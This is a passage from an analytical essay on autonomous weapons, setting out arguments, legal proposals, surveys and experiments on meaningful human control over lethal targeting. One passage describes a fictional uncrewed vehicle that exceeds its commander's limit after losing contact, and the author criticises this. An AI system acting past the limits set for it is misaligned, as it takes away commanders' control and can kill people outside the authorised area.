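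A weapon that kills fewer people unlawfully than soldiers do can still kill more people overall, because soldiers sometimes spare enemy fighters. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 enemy fighters come within range of a unit whose soldiers spare 10 of them, kill the other 90 and unlawfully kill 8 civilians. In the same situation, a weapon kills all 100 fighters and unlawfully kills 2 civilians. The soldiers commit four times as many unlawful killings, but they kill 98 people in total and the weapon kills 102. The weapon causes more deaths whenever the fighters the soldiers would have spared outnumber the unlawful killings it prevents.

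Many people would still prefer the weapon in this example, because they think six civilian lives matter more than ten fighters' lives. A fighter whom a soldier spares may also kill someone the next day. The result depends on how often soldiers hold fire, and Shany and Shereshevsky give anecdotes about this but no count.

A commander could also build some restraint into the weapon, such as an order to attack only vehicles. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument would weaken if engineers could make a weapon that held back as people do, but they see few signs that states plan to build one. They add that any mercy from such a weapon would itself be programmed. Suppose a weapon spared one lawful target in ten at random. Every target would have some hope of surviving, but few people would call this mercy. If they are right, it matters that somebody can choose to spare the target, and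 an uncertain outcome is not enough.

### Soldiers who abuse their discretion

Soldiers can also use their freedom to do worse than the law allows. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite, points out that anyone who counts the cases of compassion must also count those in which soldiers deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that anger and cruelty cause unlawful killings, but answer that they are defending choice itself, whatever the motive. This is hard to accept from the point of view of a massacre's victims, who gain nothing from the soldiers' ability to choose differently.

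The law offers a better answer because it permits mercy and forbids cruelty, and designers could build weapons that do the same. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who thinks machines could obey the law better than soldiers, has proposed software he calls an ethical governor, which would block unlawful actions. An army could combine this with human approval, so that the weapon fires only if a person decides to attack and the software detects no protected person. Soldiers could still show mercy, but they would be less able to commit crimes.

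Under this arrangement, the operator would need a radio link and enough time to decide, and software mistakes could stop soldiers from defending themselves. But an army could use an accurate machine and still allow a soldier to show mercy.

Shany and Shereshevsky's argument also requires less of the human operator than it first seems to. They say that an officer's formal ability to refuse a decision-support system's recommendations preserves human agency, even if the officer usually defers to the software. An officer who approved a target every few seconds could therefore meet their standard while failing Asaro's conditions on time and information. They accept that careless approval raises other serious concerns. But a treaty drafter who relied on their argument alone could end up with the kind of nominal control that the campaign group Article 36 wanted the word "meaningful" to exclude.

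### Power without anyone to refuse

In 2013 Heyns repeated a remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. He warned that states could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations and terrorise their own people. A ruler with enough of these weapons would need far fewer people to carry out a massacre than today, and so would face fewer who might refuse, warn the victims or tell the press.

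A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If each person who receives an unlawful order has a probability *r* of refusing, and each decides independently, the probability that at least one of *n* people refuses is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, the probability that somebody refuses is about 92 per cent when the order needs 50 people and about 10 per cent when it needs two.

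The figures are invented, and assuming that soldiers decide independently probably overstates how effective refusal is. Soldiers face pressure from their comrades, so if the first few obey, the rest may well obey too. A commander can also replace one person who refuses. Autonomous weapons still need mechanics, programmers and people to load them, who could also refuse, although they might not know what the weapons were for.

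A low error rate doesn't remove this danger. Tests might show that a weapon rarely hits civilians when its owner wants to obey the law, but the owner may later change the target profile. Software that blocked unlawful orders would help only if the person giving the orders could not switch it off.

Requiring a person to approve every strike doesn't fully solve the problem either, since one loyal officer could approve thousands. If the argument is right, armies should limit how many people one person can kill without others' cooperation. They could set this limit before an operation, for instance by requiring several officers to authorise a large launch.

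Most of this is still prediction. Soldiers have refused to shoot, but they have also carried out many massacres, so history suggests that refusal can help, but not that it reliably does. No government is known to have used an army of autonomous weapons against its own people. Heyns did have evidence that states had readily used remotely piloted drones outside recognised battlefields. Because those drones had human operators, this evidence shows how states may extend the use of a convenient weapon, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody can refuse.

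### Escalation at machine speed

Asaro also warns that autonomous weapons could start or widen a conflict when no political leader wants it. For example, one side's weapon might misclassify a patrol as an attack and fire. The other side's weapons detect the shot and fire back, and the first side's remaining weapons register the return fire as confirmation of an attack. Many exchanges could follow before either government learned of the first mistake. Each response might look lawful by itself, as a defence against an actual attack, so a low rate of unlawful strikes would not prevent the escalation.

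His evidence is an analogy with the stock market. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, in the Dow Jones share index. This shows that automatic systems can push each other into a result that none of their owners intended. But the trading programs reacted to prices in a shared market, and opposing weapons might interact much less. The analogy makes escalation plausible, but it can't be used to estimate how likely escalation is.

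Requiring a person to decide before the first shot, and having a reliable way to stop the weapons afterwards, would deal with most of this danger. People would not have to approve each strike in a battle their governments had already chosen to fight. The requirement is hardest to meet for weapons that defend ships against missiles, because the ship could be lost before a person decides.

Asaro also worries that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. This may be right, but remotely operated weapons keep soldiers out of danger too, so the concern applies to military robots in general. Letting a person choose the targets would do little to address it.

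### The Martens Clause

Some lawyers think existing law already takes account of moral objections like these through the Martens Clause, which appears in the preamble to the Hague Convention of 1907 and in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under the clause, people in situations that treaties do not specifically regulate remain protected by principles that include the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

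Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. Heyns read it as prohibiting weapons that go against the public conscience. Shany and Shereshevsky more cautiously think it could support a requirement for human control, because no treaty rule clearly permits or forbids autonomous weapons, but they note that the clause's scope is contested.

They also warn that states may reject a specific duty that lawyers draw from a general principle. In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC argued from the principles of humanity and military necessity that soldiers should use the least harmful means even against legitimate targets. Major states and many military lawyers rejected this part of the guidance. States might also copy the method and stretch military necessity to justify attacks that the present rules don't clearly allow.

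Shany and Shereshevsky see a firmer basis in human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Heyns and Shany were members, said that the right to life includes a life with dignity, and that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless their use has been established to conform with the right to life and other international law. This falls short of a ban, and Shany and Shereshevsky are unsure whether states will accept their reading. They would prefer a new rule written for autonomous weapons.

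### What the public thinks

An appeal to the public conscience needs evidence of what the public thinks. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, set quotas for age, gender and region, and excluded people who answered carelessly.

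The respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes, and three were lethal. Within each group, the uses ranged from software that only informs people to a system that acts alone. The respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives average answers from eight of the countries.

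| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
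| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

China had the highest average across all six uses, at 5.39. The fully autonomous lethal system received the lowest rating of the six in all nine countries, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom.

Campaigners could cite the last column, and their opponents the one before it. The two results are hard to reconcile, since people who strongly agreed that machines should never decide on life and death also gave lukewarm support to a machine that does. The wording may partly explain this, because the question described a defence system that destroys enemy "units", which some people may have taken to mean vehicles. An attacking drone that hunts individuals would probably have scored lower. Many people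 also declined to judge, and in France only 674 of the 1,000 respondents rated the autonomous system.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society. After adjusting for other attitudes, each extra point of agreement with this belief was associated with an overall rating about 0.45 points higher across the six uses. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to the overall rating, but it was associated with lower support for the autonomous lethal system. The survey cannot show that any of these attitudes caused the others.

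The survey gives governments a reason to expect more public resistance to autonomous killing than to other military uses of AI, but it doesn't establish that the public conscience condemns autonomous weapons. It also had no question about whether people would accept a weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, so it can't show how firm their objections are. And it left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have had more reason to think about military AI.

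### Which arguments need a person at every strike

| Argument | The human decision it calls for | Is a person needed at each strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Asaro's dignity principle | An informed and considered choice of target | Yes |
| Heyns's appeal to the enemy's humanity | A choice by someone who can perceive the victim and relent | Yes |
| Killing for the right reasons | Reasons that apply to everyone the weapon may kill | Not if the possible targets are few and alike |
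| Freedom to hold fire | A real chance to stop the attack | Yes, but a supervisor with a veto is enough |
| Power without anyone to refuse | Cooperation by enough people who know what the weapons will do | No, the decisions can come earlier |
| Escalation | A decision to open fire and the means to stop | No, except at the start |
| Public conscience | Some human control over lethal force | Unclear |

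The arguments for having a person decide each strike are about killing people, so they give no reason to have a person approve each shot at an incoming missile. They apply to a strike on a radar or a vehicle only if somebody may be in or near it. Rules based on these arguments could require a human decision for every strike that may kill someone, and for defences against uncrewed targets, limit only where and when a crew may switch them on.

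## Setting the conditions for meaningful human control

A rule requiring a human decision before every potentially lethal strike would achieve little if an officer could comply by pressing a button without considering the target. Article 36, the group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", left states to work out what such control involves. A reviewer who has to accept or reject a particular weapon needs a more detailed definition.

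Article 36 (2016) bases the requirement for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer signals a target, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. Human control is therefore necessary and has to be substantial. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) applies the phrase to the selection and engagement of targets, which includes when, where and how people use a weapon, what or whom they use it against, and what effects it has.

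### Article 36's key elements

Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, prepared a list of four elements for the Geneva talks in April 2016:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person makes a timely judgement and starts the attack, and someone can intervene in time if necessary.
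- People are accountable for the result, including those who produce and maintain the weapon as well as the commander.

To meet the condition on information, a commander who wants to send a munition to search for rocket launchers must know which objects the software will treat as launchers, how far the explosion will throw fragments and whether civilians live nearby. This information goes out of date, so a sound judgement may no longer hold a few hours later.

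A weapon's predictability also depends on its surroundings. Article 36 argues that in equally complex surroundings, a larger search area or a longer search always means less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's aims may change. But a large area of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land, so a treaty could not sensibly set one maximum search area for every environment.

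Article 36 applies these elements to each attack, because the law of war requires people to judge attacks one by one. It fears that armies with autonomous weapons will stretch the meaning of "an attack". If an army treated a week-long hunt for tanks across a province as a single attack, a commander might judge the whole operation lawful even though some of its strikes were not. Weapons reviewers would also apply looser legal tests as armies used the weapon more broadly. In *Human control and autonomous weapons*, Article 36 therefore insists on control at the most basic tactical level, and on measures that work before, during and after the weapon's use.

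A reviewer can use the four elements to decide what to ask, but not to judge whether the answers are good enough. Article 36 acknowledges this and says states still have to decide how much of each element is sufficient.

In 2015 the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons, proposed three similar conditions. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers, testers and trainers must have done their work well enough for operators to control the weapon effectively. Unlike Article 36, Horowitz and Scharre did not list intervention after launch separately, so a missile that nobody can recall could meet their conditions if the person who fired it knew enough.

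### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, based their 2018 account of control on responsibility. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the account builds on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, under which people are morally responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these ideas into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines, which they called tracking and tracing.

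A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher without harming the farmers who live nearby, and a family stops its car beside the launcher. The system tracks the commander's reasons if the weapon or its supervisor detects the family and stops the strike. If the weapon identifies the launcher and attacks anyway, the system fails the condition, even though its software worked as programmed.

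The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designed or used the system understood what it could do and appreciated their own moral responsibility for its effects. Suppose the weapon hits a lorry loaded with pipes. The condition holds if the officer who launched it knew that it sometimes mistakes pipes for launch tubes and accepted responsibility for using it near a building site. It fails if only the engineers knew about the weakness and only the officer knew about the building site, because no one involved then understood enough to answer for the strike.

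Neither condition requires a person to approve each target. An autonomous weapon could pass if it reliably responded to the right reasons, while a remotely operated weapon could fail because its operator did not understand it. For tracing, a reviewer can check whether the person who launches the weapon knows its weaknesses. Tracking is much harder to check, because nobody can list in advance every reason that might matter on a battlefield. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as closer to a philosophy of control than to a theory engineers can apply directly.

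### Levels of supervision and a strict default

Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who wanted to keep his autonomous vacuum cleaner, proposed a scale of human supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, modified it slightly and used these five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests several targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
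3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets to achieve goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, think earlier proposals failed because they applied one rule to every weapon. They criticise a Dutch proposal that commanders exercise control when they plan an operation, because such control works poorly for targets that appear unexpectedly, especially among civilians. But a strict rule for every weapon would restrict even guns that only shoot down missiles.

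They propose a strict default with exceptions instead. A person must normally work at level 1 or 2, and states may agree internationally to allow less control for particular weapons and settings. The main rules are as follows:

| Type of attack | Least human control that may be acceptable |
|---|---|
| Any attack without an agreed exception | Level 2 |
| Attack on military targets that people already know about and can locate with reasonable certainty | Level 3 |
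| Attack on an unexpected target in structured surroundings, after a person confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are there | Level 3 |
| Defence of a site or vehicle with people inside, for example by Phalanx | Level 4 |

Level 5 is never acceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a strong reason to return to level 1 or 2 if a weapon loiters, operates in a swarm or makes decisions learned from data, because its behaviour is harder to predict.

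The default is stricter than a ban on autonomous weapons. A level 3 weapon can't fire until a person approves, so it isn't usually defined as autonomous, but this scheme would still forbid its use in most attacks. One reason might be that an operator at level 2 has to compare targets, while an operator at level 3 can start approving them out of habit.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) expect the person to prevent unlawful harm when the machine goes wrong, remain accountable for the attack, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision. An exception is justified only if the person can still do all three. They think the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli munition that hunts radars, raises legal and ethical concerns because it can search for up to nine hours, during which civilians may come into view. This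 use would put it at level 5 and therefore make it unacceptable. Armed forces that have relied on Harpy for decades would probably resist such a rule.

The table below compares the proposals.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Must a person approve each target? | Difficulty for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Understandable technology, accurate information, timely judgement and accountability in each attack | Not if the targets belong to one limited attack | It sets no thresholds |
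| Horowitz and Scharre | Informed decisions, enough knowledge to judge lawfulness, and sound design, testing and training | No | It has no separate condition on intervention after launch |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | A system that responds to human moral reasons, and a person who understands it and can answer for it | No | Nobody can list all the relevant reasons |
| Sharkey's levels | A description of how people and programs share the work | At levels 1 to 3 | Someone still has to decide which level each use needs |
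| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Level 1 or 2, unless states agree on an exception | Yes, except in some defensive uses | States have to negotiate every exception |

### The Red Cross's practical limits

The ICRC's proposals are meant to make up for what the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know about the coming strike. ICRC (2021) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, it recommends a combination of limits but sets no figures, so the examples in this table are only illustrations.

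| Limit on | Example | What the user regains |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships | Confidence that a lawful target at launch will still be lawful at the strike |
| Duration | Six minutes of searching | Information that is still current when the weapon strikes |
| Area | A particular 10 km² of forest | Knowledge of who and what is there |
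| Scale | One strike for each launch | The chance to think again before more force follows |
| Situation of use | Open sea far from shipping lanes and fishing areas | A much lower risk of harming civilians |
| Supervision and intervention | A live picture and a working stop command | The ability to notice a change and stop the attack |

The limit on target types addresses the problem that an object's legal status can change. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. A warship's status doesn't change so easily. In August 2026 the ICRC objected that the expert group's draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and asked states to restore the restriction. Under that restriction, an army could not use an autonomous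 weapon against a civilian bus full of soldiers, though a person could still choose to attack the bus with another weapon.

Limits on duration, area and scale help the user foresee what the weapon might do. They also make supervision easier, because an operator can follow one munition over a small wood more closely than fifty over a province. The limit on the situation of use addresses two dangers. A civilian car may match a profile meant for military jeeps, and civilians may be standing next to a real jeep. Armed forces can reduce both dangers by fencing off a base or closing an area of sky to aircraft.

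An operator can stop an attack only if the weapon still receives commands. The ICRC now also suggests that weapons destroy or disable themselves where necessary. This could stop a weapon from searching indefinitely after it loses contact.

Because armed forces already observe many of these limits, a treaty that made them compulsory would affect future weapons more than today's.

Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input at earlier stages, such as design and testing, can't replace the user's control during a specific attack, because the law requires judgements about that attack. Good engineering is still necessary, since a commander can't judge what an unpredictable weapon will do.

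### How long a weapon may search

A simple calculation shows how the limits work together. All the figures are invented for illustration. A munition searches a strip 1 km wide while flying at 100 km/h. The area contains two civilian vehicles per 10 km² that look like the target, and the software has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking each of them for it. The expected number of false matches is

search width × speed × time × lookalikes per km² × chance of mistaking each one

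In 30 minutes the munition covers 50 km² and passes 10 lookalikes, so the expected number of false matches is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The table compares this with a six-minute search.

| Search time | Area covered | Civilian lookalikes | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 km² | 2 | 0.1 | About 10 per cent |
| 30 minutes | 50 km² | 10 | 0.5 | About 40 per cent |

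Each of the ICRC's limits affects this calculation. Restricting the munition to air-defence radars would probably reduce the number of lookalikes and the chance of mistaking one for a target. Using it where there are no civilian vehicles would bring the number of lookalikes close to zero. Launching ten munitions, each searching a separate strip for 30 minutes, would raise the expected number of false matches from 0.5 to 5. A supervisor who caught four out of five false matches in time would reduce wrongful strikes as much as shortening the search from 30 minutes to six, but a reviewer would need evidence that operators catch that many.

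A shorter search doesn't necessarily make each strike safer. If enemy launchers are spread out as evenly as the lookalikes, a six-minute search finds a fifth as many of both as a 30-minute search, and the same proportion of strikes will be mistaken. The limit helps most when the commander already knows roughly where to look. If a reconnaissance drone has located one launcher within 10 km² of forest, the munition can search that area in six minutes. Searching for 30 minutes would add 40 km² and eight more lookalikes, but no additional launcher. A strict limit on area and time encourages commanders to find out more before launch.

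The calculation doesn't account for civilian vehicles clustering on roads and in villages, or for more that may arrive during the search. It also ignores deliberate deception and people standing near a real launcher. The last column of the table assumes that errors are independent, but software that mistakes one lorry for a launcher will probably mistake others of the same model. The expected number of false matches also differs from the number of wrongful strikes, because a munition that explodes at its first match can't strike a second object. A reviewer would still have to decide whether a 10 per cent chance of a false match is acceptable.

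### The objection that the phrase is too vague

The United States has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous, according to Liu and Xu. Its directive on autonomous weapons calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Article 36 replies that critics are focusing on the wrong word. States would still have to specify the control they require if they chose "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" instead. It prefers "meaningful" because the word sets a general standard, whereas what counts as "appropriate" depends on the context. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the ambiguity has been useful because it let governments with different views discuss a common idea before they agreed on its content.

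This is a good reply to anyone who prefers "appropriate", which is no clearer. The ambiguity helps diplomats start a negotiation, but it hinders a reviewer, who needs to know how large an area or how long a search is acceptable. The phrase becomes useful only when a treaty or a national policy adds specific requirements, such as the ICRC's limits or Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels.

The American wording also differs in asking for judgement rather than control. A commander could make a careful judgement before launching a weapon and then be unable to act on a change of mind. Article 36 argues that people need some form of control to act on their legal judgement, including when they have a duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The United States reasonably argues that a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town need different levels of human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this,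 but want states to agree on the exceptions together so that no government can decide for itself what is appropriate.

### Speed, lost links and meaningful human command

Some military researchers object to the word "control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that close human control wastes the advantages of autonomy, because a person slows the machine down and an enemy can jam the radio link the person depends on. They find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy a demand for human control.

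The objection is strong against constant supervision of every weapon, but few of the proposals above require that. Article 36 says a chance to intervene may be necessary when a weapon operates for a longer time, which could allow short attacks without a link. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow defensive guns to fire at machine speed while a person supervises. In other attacks, their default would slow an army somewhat. Defina accepts this, and suggests that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed.

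Jamming is a harder problem, because a weapon that depends on a supervisor's stop command can't safely continue when the command can't reach it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme would require the weapon to stop selecting targets when jammed. The ICRC doubts that the alternative, letting the weapon select targets autonomously, is as attractive as its supporters claim. It argues that autonomous weapons make targeting less precise, because the user knows less about the eventual target, and that armies can still use new technology to improve weapons whose targets people choose.

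Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They take the idea from mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result to achieve and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Under their proposal, a machine could be a subordinate. Kate Devitt had used the same phrase in 2023 for a different scheme, in which people specify in advance what an autonomous system may do, much as patients leave instructions about their future medical care.

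Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional story about an uncrewed vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the slowest is well hidden but steep, and the third is partly covered by trees. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to report back if leaving it would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

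The story makes a good case for letting a machine choose a route. A vehicle that waited for permission might have let the soldier die, and the commander might still have been able to correct a mistaken detour. But the vehicle never chooses a target, which is the decision most in dispute. Suppose a munition ordered to search 10 km² lost its link and went beyond that area to find a launcher. If it hit a family's lorry there, the commander's later approval would not undo the deaths. Hepworth and colleagues treat the vehicle's decision to exceed its limit as disciplined initiative, but the same behaviour in a weapon would defeat the purpose of the limit.

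Mission command also depends on qualities that machines lack. Hepworth and colleagues concede that a commander and a machine can't trust each other as two soldiers can, though they think a commander can have enough confidence in a machine that has performed reliably within set bounds. They also say that people remain accountable, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the machine's deployment. But this doesn't guarantee that anyone in the chain understood enough to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

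An army could use mission command for most of what a robot does but fix the limits on what it may attack, where and for how long. The robot could choose its own route, speed and hiding places in pursuit of the commander's aims, but it would have no authority to extend those limits if it lost contact. A reviewer could test this by cutting the radio link and placing a target the robot would otherwise attack just outside the permitted area.

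## Checking whether the person in charge is really deciding

A reviewer can cut a robot's radio link to see whether it respects its limits, but testing the officer who approves its targets is harder. The record of a strike usually shows that somebody approved it, but looks the same whether the officer studied the target for ten minutes or pressed a button out of habit.

Even a careful, well-trained officer's approval can become a formality. Her screen might show a building, its coordinates and the label "weapons store", and she has half a minute before the next proposal arrives. The label and the picture both come from the software that proposed the target, so she has nothing independent to check them against. She has already approved 200 proposals today, and none of them looked wrong. Her commander wants more strikes and has started asking why her shift approves fewer than the others. Approving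 takes one click, but to refuse, she has to write an explanation and wait for a superior to accept it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. It can lead an officer to approve a wrong target that the software proposes, or to overlook a danger because the software gave no warning. People also sometimes reject correct advice, a mistake known as algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the *Vincennes* crew, who disregarded their ship's computers. An officer who often disagrees with the software is therefore not necessarily deciding well.

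### How much time each target gets

Three officers on an eight-hour shift have 24 hours between them. If software proposes 100 targets during the shift, they can spend a little over 14 minutes on each, but if it proposes 1,000, they have about 86 seconds.

These are upper limits. If breaks, briefings and handovers take up a quarter of the shift, the 86 seconds fall to 65. Proposals also arrive unevenly. If 200 of the 1,000 come in a single hour, the officers have 54 seconds for each one, and even less if a second officer has to confirm every approval.

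The same arithmetic gives the number of officers an army needs. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes, because the officer has to open recent pictures of the site, read where the intelligence came from and look for civilians nearby. Three officers can check 144 proposed targets in a shift. The army would need 21 officers to check 1,000 in the same time. If it has only three, they must leave 856 for later or approve some without a proper check.

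Armies buy this software partly to do more with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System, performed about as well with 20 people as a targeting cell of over 2,000 did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This isn't necessarily bad for human judgement. If the software gathers documents that an officer used to spend nine minutes finding, she can make the same decision in one minute. But a commander may use the time saved to strike more targets rather than to give anyone more time to think.

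### Experiments with wrong advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examines what people do when a machine contradicts them and they cannot check who is right. In each of 12 rounds, participants watched eight grey images flash past, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. The robot's advice was random and disagreed with the participant half the time.

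| | Experiment 1: 135 people in a laboratory | Experiment 2: 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Disagreements in which people changed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Disagreements in which people reversed the decision to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Anyone who ignored the robot would have kept the accuracy of their first answers. After the robot disagreed with them, people in the second experiment were less accurate than if they had tossed a coin.

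The robot's manner made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1 per cent with a machine that only displayed its opinion in a text box. The text box is closer to what an officer in a headquarters would see.

These participants had good reason to be unsure, and they rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100. They couldn't look at the marked image again, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, so they had little chance of finding out that the robot was useless. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who have neither independent information nor feedback. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it as a model of how armed forces identify targets.

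An earlier survey let people check the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which could be right or wrong, and respondents could change their answer. Some respondents learned that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still under way. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those with more background. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the survey included few experts.

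Horowitz and Kahn collected those answers in 2022. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the survey group in 9.0 per cent.

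Those percentages include trials in which nobody could have made this mistake because the advice was right. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. A reviewer should use these higher figures, because the question is how often a person catches the software's errors. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it hadn't.

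Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrusted good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. This result looks less secure, because the count seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so following it required no switch. They describe their sample as trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of the rounds. That makes about 519 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516, nearly all of them.

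It is also uncertain why the cadets did better. They had more training in AI, but they were also more accurate in the practice rounds (77 per cent against 52), they answered three years later, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped but say they can't prove it.

People accepted wrong advice far less often in the aircraft task than in Holbrook's. The two studies differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the most plausible reason is that people identifying aircraft could still check the picture against a guide. If that is right, an army would gain more by giving officers separate evidence to check the advice against than by warning them about automation bias.

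People may find it harder to reject a machine's advice when the machine is more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a medical study from August 2026, physicians answered questions with help from a language model that cited sources. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, a supporting citation raised the share who accepted the correction from 34 to 77 per cent. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, a supporting citation cut the share who kept their answer from 92 to 35 per cent.

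Something similar could happen in targeting. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the Maven platform uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. An officer who reads a well-written justification may find it harder to refuse the target, though nobody has shown that officers respond to these justifications the way physicians responded to citations.

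Pressure to agree can come from people as well as machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with an adviser for three months. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a person. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

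The dilemma had no agreed right answer, so these changes aren't mistakes, and some cadets might have changed their minds on reflection without any advice. But a cadet who switches answers and then switches back within a single session has not made the settled judgement that a treaty drafter probably has in mind.

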